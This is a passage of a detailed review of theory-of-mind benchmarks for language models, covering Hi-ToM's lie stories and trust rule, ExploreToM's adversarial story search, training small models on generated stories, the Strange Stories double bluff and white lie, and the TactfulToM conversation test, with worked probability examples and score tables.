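They also report joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if the model also got every lower-order question about the same story right. This guards against lucky answers, since a model that gets Emma's belief wrong has no sound basis for saying what Isabella thinks Emma thinks. As the number of lies in a story rose from none to four, GPT-4's joint accuracy dropped by 32% on first-order questions, 18.1% on second-order, 16% on third-order and 11% on fourth-order. Its joint accuracy on fourth-order questions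 was generally close to zero, which probably left less room for lies to lower it. Story length may also explain some of the drop. Both sample stories have two claims in their single chapter, so a story with four is likely to have more chapters, and longer stories were harder anyway.

GPT-4 often answered a simpler question than the one it was given. Its first-order and second-order answers for the same story matched 72.4% of the time, although the correct answers matched only 30.9% of the time.

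He et al. also read 150 of GPT-4's explanations. In one, GPT-4 reasoned that Emma had no reason to doubt Carter because he had spoken to her privately. Privacy is irrelevant under the trust rule, so GPT-4 had replaced the rule with a different basis for trust. In another story, Benjamin saw a cat and never mentioned it, but GPT-4 suggested that he had lied about the cat to distract everyone from his real plan.

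### Scores since then

Later models have done better, though it is hard to tell by how much. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.0% for GPT-4o and 70.2% for DeepSeek-v3. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 Hi-ToM questions, while You and colleagues (2026) used all 600. Both teams asked the models to reason step by step.

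| Model | Lei's 400 questions | You's 600 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Sol | Not tested | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8% | Not tested |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not tested | 62.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash's two scores differ by more than 20 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between models. The conflicting answers may have contributed, along with differences in prompts and settings. All these figures combine stories with and without lies, so they don't show whether models still do worse on stories with lies.

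Lei and colleagues raised the scores to between 98.5% and 100% with a procedure called RecToM. The language model first turns each sentence into a simple fact and separates lasting changes, such as a move, from passing events, such as a claim. To work out what Isabella thinks Emma thinks, RecToM starts with the full record of the story, removes whatever Isabella could not observe and fills the gaps with her earlier beliefs, revised by any claims she accepts under the rules. It then repeats this for Emma, starting from Isabella's version of events. The answer is the pear's location in the resulting version.

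When You and colleagues adapted RecToM for their own experiments, they got only 61% to 80% on Hi-ToM, so the near-perfect scores may depend on how Lei and colleagues prepared the questions. Still, the high scores suggest that once a model is told the trust rule, it can get the right answers by applying the rule mechanically. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they designed RecToM for tests that spell out such rules.

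### How many beliefs a question really involves

A high score on fourth-order questions might not show that a model can handle four nested beliefs. In Hi-ToM's other sample story, Charlotte publicly claims that the carrot is in a green envelope, and the question is where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks it is. Everyone heard the claim and knows that William left before Charlotte, so everyone expects him to believe her. The answer is the green envelope, and a model that ignored the first three names would still get it right.

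You et al. measure this with what they call effective order. They split a nested question into stages: what Charlotte thinks, what Charlotte thinks Jack thinks, and so on. For each stage, they find the latest event in the story that settles it. The effective order is the number of different events they find. If all the characters watched the last move together, that event settles every stage, so even a fourth-order question has an effective order of one.

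Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and the average is 2.07. He et al. had hoped that lies would stop models from getting the right answer just by naming the object's first or last location. Figures from You et al. suggest that this partly worked.

| | Stories without claims | Stories with claims |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order questions that need two events | 29.3% | 57.8% |
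| Fourth-order questions that need four events | 0% | 6.7% |
| Second-order questions with the same answer as a simpler question | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| Fourth-order questions with the same answer as a simpler question | 89.3% | 77.8% |

Claims give listeners information that differs from what they saw, which makes these questions harder to reduce to simpler ones. Even so, most fourth-order questions in stories with claims have the same answer as a simpler question.

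In response, You and colleagues wrote HopToM, a new set of stories in which every question in the main set requires as many events as it has nested beliefs. The stories include deception and misperception as well as missed events. When GPT-6 Sol answered directly, it scored 92.0% on first-order questions but only 32.5% on fourth-order ones. With extended reasoning, the four models in the study averaged 60.5% on fourth-order questions. In a small pilot study, people got 6.7% of the fourth-order questions right, but they could not reread the stories.

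### Searching for hard stories

Sclar and colleagues' generator, ExploreToM, looks for stories that a particular model gets wrong. Its characters can do more than those in ToMi or Hi-ToM. They can carry an object to another room or change it, for example by salting an apple. They can chat about a topic, or tell one person or a whole room where something is. One character can also secretly watch another, or miss an event in the same room because of a distraction.

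The generator builds a story a few actions at a time and questions the model about each partial story. It uses A* search, a standard method for finding a good path through a large number of options. Each partial story $s$ gets a score, and the search prefers to extend stories with low ones:

$$f(s) = g(s) + \alpha\left(1-\frac{d}{P}\right)$$

Here $g(s)$ is the proportion of questions the model answers correctly. The program also tries $P$ random continuations of the story, and $d$ is the number that meet the researcher's requirements, such as having three characters. Sclar and colleagues set $P$ to 50 and $\alpha$ to 0.1. If the model answers 4 out of 10 questions correctly and 10 of the 50 continuations qualify, the score is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.48. A story on which the model answers 6 out of 10 correctly scores at least 0.6, so the search extends the harder story, with the score of 0.48,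 first.

ExploreToM's characters communicate, but Sclar and colleagues describe no action for lying. In one example, Alexander puts a map in a cardboard tube and tells Leslie, who tells Peyton. Victoria then moves the map to a plastic bin. Peyton now has a false belief that comes from a report that was true when he heard it. The last-message rule predicts this belief correctly, while the last-seen rule gives no prediction because Peyton has never seen the map. If every message is true and every listener accepts it, the answerer doesn't need to decide whom to trust.

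The paper's best-known result, a low of 9% accuracy for GPT-4o, comes from stories in which people could only enter, leave and move an object between containers and rooms, so it doesn't measure how the model handles testimony. When characters could also pass on information, GPT-4o scored 24%. The search had selected the stories behind both scores because GPT-4o did badly on them, so the scores don't reflect its performance on typical stories. On a broader sample of the stories generated to challenge it, GPT-4o scored 61%.

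GPT-4o made many of its errors on questions that have the same answer for every character, because all the characters have the same information. It got only 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions on which the characters' beliefs differed. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models have trouble keeping track of events in general.

Lu and colleagues later tested models on 1,066 questions from the ExploreToM data. GPT-4o scored 67.4%, GPT-4o-mini 69.3% and DeepSeek-v3 65.0%. Both papers tested the same GPT-4o model, and its score rose from 9% to 67.4% because the stories were different. ExploreToM's questions are also usually simpler than they look. A study by You and colleagues found that only 6.6% of 3,298 second-order questions about locations require two different events.

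### For and against a stated trust rule

Without a trust rule, Hi-ToM's questions about lies would have no single right answer. Emma saw the pear in the suitcase and then heard Aiden, who tends to lie, say that it was in the drawer. Some readers would expect her to believe him and others would not, and Mitchell's experiments suggest that adults' answers would also depend on whether they knew the claim was true. A program that marks answers automatically can't allow for such differences. The rule also makes errors easier to interpret, because a model that gets Emma's belief wrong has failed to apply a rule it was given, rather than judged Aiden's honesty differently.

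The drawback of Hi-ToM's rule is that the answerer no longer has to weigh any evidence. The friend's reliability in the popcorn calculation could take any value, but this rule allows only two. A speaker who left after the listener counts as 100% reliable, and one who left before counts as 50%, which means that the listener ignores what he says. A predictor can work out where Emma thinks the object is from the last claim she heard from anyone who left after her. If she heard none, she thinks it is where she last saw it.

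This procedure works without detecting a lie, since Emma would believe Aiden equally if he were telling the truth. It also ignores good evidence. Isabella watched Aiden put the pear in the blue crate before he left. If he were honest but out of date, he would have said it was in the crate. He said it was in the drawer, so she can infer that he is lying rather than mistaken. Hi-ToM's questions are only about where things are, so none of them tests this inference. If Aiden left after Isabella in a later chapter, she would believe his next claim under the rule, even though she had caught him lying.

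Exit order is also a poor guide when it is unrelated to what the speaker knows. At the end of the pear story, Emma privately tells Isabella that a radish is in a red suitcase. Nobody in the story has seen a radish. Under the rule, Isabella ignores Emma's claim because Isabella left after her, even though Isabella has no other information about the radish.

None of these generators varies how often a speaker has been right in the past. Hi-ToM's claims are designed to deceive, and the messages in ExploreToM's examples are true. You et al. leave graded trust to future work.

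Questions about stories with graded trust can still have definite answers, because a generator could calculate the listener's probability and keep only the clear cases. Suppose Emma thinks there is a 30% chance that someone moved the pear after she left, and that the drawer is the only other place it could be. By the formula used for Nadia's jar, Aiden's claim should raise her probability for the drawer to 89% if she rates him 95% reliable, but only to 39% if she rates him 60% reliable. If she rates him 10% reliable, it should fall to about 5%. The generator could keep the cases with the 95% and 10% ratings and drop the one with the 60% rating.

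A model could still pass by looking up Aiden's record instead of the exit order. To prevent this, the generator would also have to vary how likely the move was. If Emma rates Aiden 80% reliable, she should give the drawer a probability of 17% if she had thought a move was 5% likely, and 80% if she had thought it was 50% likely. Aiden's record is the same in both cases, so looking it up would not be enough to find the right answer.

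### Training small models on generated stories

If a test only requires a lookup, a model might learn to pass it without working through anyone's beliefs in writing. Lu and colleagues examined this by training versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They trained on 2,000 new questions from Hi-ToM's generator, none above third order, and 1,200 from ExploreToM. They kept 600 fourth-order questions for testing.

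They trained each model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote out some reasoning and then an answer, and was rewarded for a correct answer in the right format, whether or not the reasoning made sense. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from correct answers without any reasoning. The table gives the percentage of fourth-order questions that each version answered correctly.

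| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3 billion | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7 billion, long context | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, scored 46.2%. Training on answers alone worked about as well as reinforcement learning, so the models did not need to practise explicit reasoning to pass.

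The effect of reinforcement learning on the written reasoning also depended on the model's size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88.4% shorter on average, while its score on the original Hi-ToM questions rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues call this reasoning collapse. The 7-billion-parameter models kept writing longer responses, and the long-context one usually kept track of who had seen what. Its reasoning contained useful information, since GPT-4o-mini did better than DeepSeek-v3 on the fourth-order questions when given that reasoning, even with the conclusion removed.

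Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve current tests without the explicit, human-like reasoning that the tests were meant to measure. A high score on these stories is therefore poor evidence of step-by-step reasoning about other minds. The small models may still represent beliefs, since a model could keep track of them internally without writing about them, much as an adult can answer the Sally–Anne question without thinking aloud.

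The trained models' accuracy also depended partly on how the stories were written. They scored between 90% and 96% on ExploreToM stories told as bare lists of actions, but between 70% and 78% on the same kind of story in more natural prose. Some of that drop may come from the rewriting itself. In Sclar and colleagues' check, a human reader agreed with the expected answers 99% of the time for the bare lists and 89% for the rewritten stories.

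Sclar and colleagues found a similar limit when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ExploreToM stories. The model's score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, although ExploreToM has no action for lying. On FANToM, a test based on conversations that people join and leave, its score went from 0.3% to 0.2%. Sclar and colleagues think this is probably because FANToM's conversations are far longer than the training stories.

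## Double bluffs, white lies and misunderstandings in the Strange Stories test

In the Strange Stories test, which the psychologist Francesca Happé published in 1994, participants explain why somebody in a short story says or does something odd. The behaviour makes sense once one considers what the character thinks, wants or expects. In Hi-ToM, by contrast, a model never has to explain why Aiden said that the pear was in the blue drawer.

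Happé intended the test to be harder than the standard false-belief tasks. She gave it to autistic people, people with learning disabilities, and typically developing children and adults. In 2009, White, Hill, Happé and Frith published a revised version for schoolchildren, with eight stories about mental states and several kinds of control material. In one control story, a burglar breaks into a jeweller's shop, steps over the alarm beam, and treads on something soft. Something small and furry screeches and runs past him, and the alarm sounds. The reader must infer that an animal broke the beam, but doesn't need to consider anyone's beliefs. A participant who does badly on both kinds of story probably has trouble with stories or inference in general.

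Raters give each explanation 0, 1 or 2 points. Versions for language models often cover seven types of story: a lie, pretend play, a practical joke, a white lie, a misunderstanding, sarcasm and a double bluff. In a white lie, someone says something false to please the hearer or spare their feelings. In a double bluff, someone tells the truth because they expect the hearer to take it for a lie.

### The prisoner and the tanks

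One of the double bluffs is set in a war. The Red army captures a soldier from the Blue army and wants to know where his army's tanks are. The captors know that the tanks are either by the sea or in the mountains, and they are certain the prisoner will lie to save his army. The prisoner is brave and clever. When they ask him, he says the tanks are in the mountains, which is true. The participant must explain why he says this.

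His reasoning has five steps:

1. The captors expect him to lie.
2. There are only two possible places, so they will search the one he doesn't name.
3. He realises this.
4. If he says "by the sea", they will search the mountains and find the tanks. If he says "in the mountains", they will search by the sea and find nothing.
5. He wants to save the tanks, so he says "in the mountains".

The story states the first step and the prisoner's aim, and describes him as clever. It doesn't say that he knows what his captors expect, so the reader has to infer the third step. "What does the prisoner think his captors will conclude?" is a second-order question.

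If the plan works, the captors will have a false belief because someone told them the truth. Suppose they considered the two places equally likely before the prisoner spoke, and they rate him 5% reliable. After he says "in the mountains", Bayes' rule gives a 5% probability for the mountains and 95% for the sea. The woman in the popcorn example reacts the same way to a friend she rates 10% reliable.

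Following the last-message rule or reporting where the tanks are would give the wrong answer, that the captors will search the mountains. But the rule that ignorance means error gives the right answer, because the captors haven't seen the tanks and there is only one wrong place to look. Asking where they will search would therefore be a poor test. Asking for the prisoner's reason makes that rule much less useful.

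The prisoner's best choice depends on what his captors expect. If he thinks they will search the place he doesn't name with probability $q$, telling the truth saves the tanks with probability $q$ and lying saves them with probability $1-q$. He should therefore tell the truth if $q$ is above one half. But if his captors realise how clever he is, they might expect the double bluff, in which case he should lie.

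| What the captors expect | Where they search if he says "in the mountains" | What he should say |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | Mountains | "By the sea" |
| A lie | By the sea | "In the mountains" |
| A double bluff | Mountains | "By the sea" |

The table could continue forever, with the answer changing in every row. Game theorists call a contest like this matching pennies. One player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a player whose choice is predictable will lose to an opponent who predicts it. If the prisoner and his captors reasoned equally well, he could do no better than choose his answer at random, and they would learn nothing from it. The story has a definite solution because the captors expect a lie and show no sign of having thought any further.

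Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, give the scoring guide for this story.

| Points | What the explanation mentions |
|---|---|
| 2 | The captors won't believe him and so will look in the other place, or he realises this, or it is a double bluff |
| 1 | The result he wants, such as saving the tanks or misleading the captors |
| 0 | A motive that misses the double bluff, such as fear |

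The story says that the prisoner wants to save his army, so a participant can earn one point by doing little more than copying. Writing "it's a double bluff" earns both points. Someone who recognises the type of story may therefore get full marks without working through the five steps.

### A disappointing present and a policeman's shout

The white lie needs less reasoning about evidence. In the version used in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023), a girl hopes to get a rabbit for Christmas. Her present comes in a box big enough for a rabbit, but the box contains a pile of books. She says she is really happy with the present. The right explanation is that she doesn't want to hurt her parents' feelings.

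The girl has no false belief. Her parents will have one if they trust what she says, but they may suspect the truth, particularly if they knew about the rabbit or saw her face when she opened the box. The story leaves this open, and the answer does not depend on it because it is about what she is trying to do. A participant could get full marks by knowing that people often pretend to like disappointing presents. But the prisoner's words make sense only if the participant considers what his captors will conclude from them.

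In another of Happé's stories, a character draws a false conclusion although nobody has deceived him. A burglar is running home after robbing a shop when he drops a glove. A policeman who knows nothing about the robbery sees it fall and shouts at him to stop, meaning to tell him about the glove. The burglar puts up his hands and confesses.

The shout is a misleading clue. The burglar takes it to mean that the policeman knows about the robbery. Neither shortcut predicts this belief, because he never saw the policeman find out about the robbery, and an order to stop doesn't mention it. An evidence model does predict it. Suppose he starts by giving a 10% chance that a passing policeman knows what he has done. He thinks that a policeman who knew would shout at him 90% of the time, and that one who didn't would shout 1% of the time. After the shout, his probability that the policeman knows should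 be

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.01} \approx 91\%$$

The burglar reasons well but reaches a false conclusion because he doesn't know he dropped his glove. If he had noticed it fall, he might have thought that even a policeman who didn't know about the burglary would shout half the time, and the probability that this one knew would have been only 17%. To explain the confession, a reader has to recognise that the burglar doesn't know why the policeman shouted.

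### Models from 2023 and 2024

Van Duijn and colleagues tested 11 language models in the spring of 2023 and compared them with schoolchildren aged seven to ten, though only the 37 seven- and eight-year-olds took the Strange Stories test. Participants first said whether a character's statement was true, for one point, and then explained why the character had said it, for up to two more. The statement is false in a white lie but true in a double bluff, so a participant who always answers that it is false will lose a point on the double bluff.

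The children did worse as the stories became harder. The models' scores declined less, and every model except the smallest eventually outscored the children. GPT-4 was close to perfect on all seven types. The four models trained only to continue text did worse than the children on most stories. The other seven had also been trained to follow instructions, and several of them matched or beat the children throughout. The comparison probably favors the models, because the children had to read the stories on a screen and type their explanations, which is hard at that age.

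To check whether the models were just remembering published stories, van Duijn and colleagues used three versions of each: the original, one with details such as names and objects changed, and a completely new story of the same type. The larger instruction-trained models did almost equally well on all three, while the smaller ones did worse on the new material. On the Sally–Anne tasks, the larger models' results varied more between versions, and even GPT-4 did substantially worse than the children on completely new second-order stories.

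Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the text language models are trained on. Books and online forums are full of irony, jokes and misunderstandings, so the models have been trained on many examples of people saying things they don't literally mean. They have had less exposure to reasoning that predicts where a person in a particular situation will go.

A year later, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 outscored their human participants on the Strange Stories. It was weaker at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without meaning to.

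The double bluff was the hardest story in *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which adapted van Duijn's stories for a broader set of psychological tests. Nine models scored between 85.5% and 100% on the stories. ChatGPT, Llama3-8b, Mistral-7b and Mixtral-8x7b struggled with the double bluff, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign of a general difficulty with complex second-order reasoning. The evidence for that is slim, because the percentages fit a test with only 14 points, which would put the best and worst models about two points apart, the value of a single story.

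Li and colleagues also used GPT-4 and Llama3-70b as raters. Both models had taken the test, so each helped to mark its own answers, and both scored 100%. The raters had a reference answer to compare with and usually agreed, but two models might share a tendency to overrate the same kind of explanation.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the need for raters. For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 201 new strange stories with 407 questions, partly because models might have seen the published ones in training. They wrote the stories in Chinese, inspired by social media posts, and then translated them into English. Chinese-speaking graduate students got 89.2% of the questions right. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about 83% in Chinese and 81% in English.

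When a multiple-choice question asks why someone said something, the model only has to recognise the correct explanation among four options. In a double bluff, seeing that option could reveal the trick. ToMBench's list of abilities includes white lies, selfish lies and sarcasm, but not double bluffs.

ToMBench also shows how much credit a model can get for partial understanding, because most of its stories have several questions. When Chen and colleagues counted a story as passed only if every answer was right, the models' average scores across task types fell by at least 20 percentage points, compared with 13.6 points for people.

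### Fewer cues and more distractions

The original stories give the reader a lot of help. The prisoner's story says that he wants to save his army, that he will certainly lie, and that his captors know this. Babarczy and colleagues tested whether models could manage without this help. They used 34 stories: eight from the 2009 revision about mental states, 12 about physical causes and eight about animals, plus six new ones about invented animals.

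For one set of stories, the researchers removed repetitions of the important clues, explicit mentions of mental states, and words that signal cause and effect. For another, they kept the original text and added two pieces of information that were meant to be irrelevant. The questions stayed the same. Five models answered every version five times, and one human rater marked the explanations. Thirty university students in Hungary, all fluent in English, also took part, and each read only one set.

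GPT-4o did about as well as the students overall, and the other four models did significantly worse. The mental-state stories were easy for the students and GPT-4o, with averages of at least 1.84 points out of 2. The stories about invented animals were harder for both, presumably because their knowledge of real animals couldn't help.

Babarczy and colleagues report the effects of their changes on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into odds. A figure of 8 means that a model with 8 to 1 odds of getting full marks on the original stories would have even odds on the changed ones.

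| | Odds of a higher mark divided by: cues removed | Odds of a higher mark divided by: distractions added |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.3 (not significant) | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 (not significant) | 1.5 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Phi 3, 14 billion | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 8.0 | 4.5 |

Removing cues lowered the scores of the three smaller, openly available models significantly more than it lowered the students' scores. In their conclusion, Babarczy and colleagues say the same of GPT-3.5, but their direct comparison doesn't support this (p = .136). Distractions did not affect any model significantly more than they affected the students.

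These figures pool all the stories, including those about animals and alarms, so they show that the smaller models relied heavily on explicit clues for inferences of any kind, but they don't show a particular weakness in reasoning about minds. GPT-4o matched the students, but a real difference would have been hard to detect, because only about a third of the students read each set and both GPT-4o and the students scored very highly on most stories. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

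Two seemingly irrelevant details added to the prisoner's story could explain why he tells the truth. He suffered a serious concussion during the fighting, so he might blurt out the truth because he is confused. The Blue army's tanks can also relocate very quickly, so he might tell the truth because he expects them to have moved by the time anyone gets there. Both explanations use evidence from the story, but neither would earn two points under the scoring guide because neither mentions the double bluff.

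The double bluff is still the best explanation, since the story says that he is clever and that his captors expect a lie, but a reader now has to weigh it against two others. If the additions to other stories were similar, the students may have lost marks partly because they took the new information seriously, while a participant who considered only the familiar outline would have avoided those errors.

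### Hide-and-seek and the kitchen floor

In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues reported results for newer models on van Duijn's stories. They tested the same four reasoning models they had given the altered label stories, plus Claude with its thinking switched off. All of them got full marks on lies, pretend play, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. They lost marks only on sarcasm and the double bluff.

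| Model | Sarcasm | Double bluff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Claude | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Claude, thinking off | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The scores are consistent with three stories of each type, each worth two points, so 0.83 means one lost point. The double bluff looks like the hardest type, as it did for Li and colleagues, but all the lost points came from one story.

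In that story, a very clever player in a game of hide-and-seek wants to avoid being found immediately and is choosing between a shed, which offers better cover, and a tree. The player thinks the shed is the obvious choice but hides there anyway. According to the scoring, this is a double bluff, because the seeker will expect a clever player to avoid the obvious place. DeepSeek R1 and both versions of Claude considered that explanation but decided that the shed's better cover was reason enough to hide there, since the player only needed to avoid being found straight away.

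Simple arithmetic supports their answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the seeker tries the shed first. Suppose a seeker who looks in the shed spots the player immediately only half the time, because there is so much to hide behind, but a seeker who looks at the tree always does. The risk of being spotted on the first look is then $p/2$ in the shed and $1-p$ by the tree, so the shed is safer whenever $p$ is below two thirds. If the player puts $p$ at 60%, the risks are 30% and 40%. The player should then choose the shed, without any bluff, even while expecting the seeker to look there first.

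The prisoner's story doesn't have this problem. Saying "in the mountains" can help him only through its effect on his captors, so his reason for saying it must involve what they will think. In the hide-and-seek story, the shed is useful in itself. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that the models' answer makes some logical sense, and the lost points are weak evidence that those models can't follow a double bluff.

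The sarcasm story also has a second plausible explanation. A father asks his son to clean the kitchen. The son decides to clean the inside of the cupboards too, and a packet of flour falls out and bursts. The father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok 3 mini considered sarcasm but concluded that the father had noticed only the part of the kitchen that was already clean. If so, he means what he says and has a false belief because he hasn't seen the flour.

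Which reading is right depends on what the father could see when he spoke. As with the plain-view stories, de Haan and colleagues attribute the models' errors to their inability to picture the room, where the flour would be almost impossible to miss. But GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude with its thinking off couldn't picture the room either, and they got full marks. They may have relied on the remark's exaggerated wording, which suggests sarcasm wherever the flour was.

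### Explaining and predicting

Explaining what characters do in the Strange Stories is easier than predicting it. The burglar has already confessed before the question is asked, so the reader only has to find a belief that explains why. If the story stopped at the policeman's shout, the reader would have to predict whether the burglar would surrender, run, or turn round to see what the policeman wanted. Several of these predictions might be reasonable, which is one advantage of asking for an explanation instead. But being able to explain the confession afterwards doesn't show that the reader would have predicted it.

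Li and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters for language models. They gave the same nine models 20 of Kosinski's moved-object stories, which require a prediction.

| Model | Strange Stories | Moved object |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 85% |
| Llama3-70b | 100% | 85% |
| Mixtral-8x22b | 100% | 50% |
| GLM4 | 96.5% | 50% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 96.5% | 35% |
| ChatGPT | 89.5% | 17.5% |
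| Mistral-7b | 89.5% | 5% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 85.5% | 30% |
| Llama3-8b | 85.5% | 15% |

Mistral-7b earned nearly 90% of the points for explaining lies and misunderstandings, but almost never passed a version of the Sally–Anne task. The scoring exaggerates the gap, because a model passed the Sally–Anne task only if it also answered a question about where the object really was, while a vague explanation of a strange story could earn half marks. Even so, a model that understood beliefs well enough to explain a double bluff should have little trouble with the Sally–Anne task. The high Strange Stories scores are probably due in large part to the models' familiarity with how people talk.

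The models may also have done well because they had already seen the stories. Happé's have been in print for more than 30 years. Van Duijn's new versions dealt well with this problem in 2023, but the researchers published them with their data, and de Haan and colleagues used the same set more than two years later, so the reasoning models could have seen those stories in training too. Chen and colleagues' stories are better evidence because they wrote all 201 from scratch, and GPT-4 still came within about six points of the students in Chinese. Remembered answers can't explain a score that high, but the result doesn't cover double bluffs.

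A third objection is that the original wording gives away the characters' motives. When Babarczy and colleagues shortened the stories and removed the explicit clues, GPT-4o performed only slightly worse, so the objection largely fails for that model, though it holds for the smaller models they tested.

Even if a model has neither memorised a story nor copied its motives, it could still be recognising the story's type. There are only a few types, so a model could match each story to a stock explanation. For example, someone who praises an unwanted present is telling a white lie, and a clever prisoner who tells his captors the truth is double bluffing. People may do this too, and Babarczy and colleagues cite research which suggests that the test draws on several social and linguistic skills. But psychologists have shown that people's scores on theory of mind tests correlate with their everyday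 social abilities. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that it is too early to assume the same of language models.

Changing what the captors expect would make it harder for a model to answer by recognizing the type of story. Suppose the captors think the prisoner is too frightened to lie, and he knows they think this. If he says "in the mountains", they will go straight to the tanks. "It's a double bluff" would then be the wrong explanation, and a good one would be that he has given in or made a mistake. The story could also leave out the prisoner's reply and ask a model what he should tell them. The right answer would be "in the mountains" if they expect a lie and "by the sea" if they expect the truth.

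## White lies and hostile lies in conversation

In the Strange Stories, a narrator tells the reader most of what they need to know, such as that the girl with the books had hoped for a rabbit. In ordinary conversation, people have to work out for themselves whether someone is lying, why, and who else knows. Two newer tests require language models to do the same. In both, the listener believes what he hears, so the last-message rule predicts his belief, but the speaker is harder to work out.

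### Writing a white lie without mentioning one

*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 conversations built around white lies. Each lie has three parts: the false statement, the truth and the real reason for lying. The liar and an accomplice know all three. An observer learns only the truth, and the target hears only the false statement.

GPT-4o wrote the dialogue in four steps. First, all four characters chat. Then the target and the observer leave, and the other two discuss the real reason. The observer comes back, hears the truth and leaves again. Finally, the target returns and hears the lie. The researchers never asked GPT-4o for a white lie, because it had done badly at recognising white lies and they didn't want its misunderstandings to shape the conversations. They usually generated the later parts three or four times and chose the best version. Three annotators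 then checked each conversation, and no conversation had a majority against it.

In one sample conversation, Jamey tells Marithza that he prefers casual places to upscale restaurants, which are expensive. Pearl, who missed this, later invites everyone to a new Italian restaurant, and Jamey says he has to work that weekend. According to the answer key, he wants to decline without making Pearl feel bad about choosing an expensive place.

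But nobody in the conversation says that Jamey is free. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that he has to work, a 90% chance that he would say so if he did, and a 25% chance that he would invent work if he didn't. The chance that he is telling the truth is then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.175), or about 61%. A careful reader might well conclude that he "actually has to work this weekend", which is one of the wrong answers.

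Liu and colleagues deliberately left the truth out of some conversations. In others, a character states a fact that contradicts the lie, for example that the liar has no reservation tonight. In a third group, a character states a fact that is compatible with the lie, for example that the liar hasn't decided what to do tonight.

### Who knows, who could lie and who could tell

The questions fall into several types:

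- **Comprehension:** Was the statement true?
- **Justification:** Why did the liar say it?
- **Information state:** Who knows the truth or the real reason, and what does one character believe about another's belief?
- **Lie ability:** What must the liar believe about the target's knowledge in order to tell this lie?
- **Lie detectability:** Which characters know whether the statement was true?

Twelve people answered questions about 15 of the conversations and scored at least 87% on every type of question. The table compares their scores with those of some of the models on three of these types. The models' figures combine their scores on the five kinds of lie in the test.

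| | Comprehension | Justification | Lie detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.1% | 94.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 54.8% | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 71.4% | 53.6% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.6% | 60.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, step by step | 58.3% | 75.0% | 27.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.1% | 67.9% | 23.8% |

GPT-4o scored 61.6% on questions about beliefs, compared with 88.2% for people. It scored 60.6% on lie ability, compared with 87.2% for people. Every model got both comprehension and justification right for fewer than half of the lies.

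The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks. Each person saw all the questions about a conversation together, including some that quote the real reason for the lie, but each model prompt contained only one question. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

GPT-4o's detectability score may have fallen sharply with step-by-step reasoning more because of the answer format than because of the reasoning itself. To score on this question, a model had to list exactly the right characters. When Liu and colleagues instead asked a separate yes-or-no question about each character, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score from 45% to 54%, which is still close to guessing.

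The models did best on lies that contradict common knowledge, which a model can recognize as false without following who said what to whom. GPT-4o answered all nine comprehension questions correctly when the lie protected someone's imagination, as when adults tell a child that Santa is real. It answered only 15 of 36 correctly when a character was avoiding a social engagement, as Jamey was.

### DeepSeek-V3's odd result

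DeepSeek-V3 seemed worse at detecting lies when nobody in the conversation stated the truth, but better at identifying which characters could detect them. Its comprehension score was 79.41% when the conversation included a fact that contradicted the lie and 34.78% when it didn't. It correctly listed the characters who could detect the lie 26.47% of the time with such a fact and 39.13% of the time without one.

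Liu and colleagues suggest that the model tracked which characters had access to which information, without considering the motive for the lie. When the truth wasn't stated, it had less information to track. The correct list was presumably shorter too, since an observer who never heard the truth can't know that the statement is false. If so, a model could name the right people without recognising the lie.

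But the difference may not be meaningful. The percentages correspond to 9 correct answers out of 34 and 9 out of 23, so three fewer correct answers in the second group would have removed it. GPT-4o's score instead fell from 3 out of 34 to 1 out of 23. The two groups also contained different stories, because not every lie could be written at every level.

### Choosing a motive and stating one

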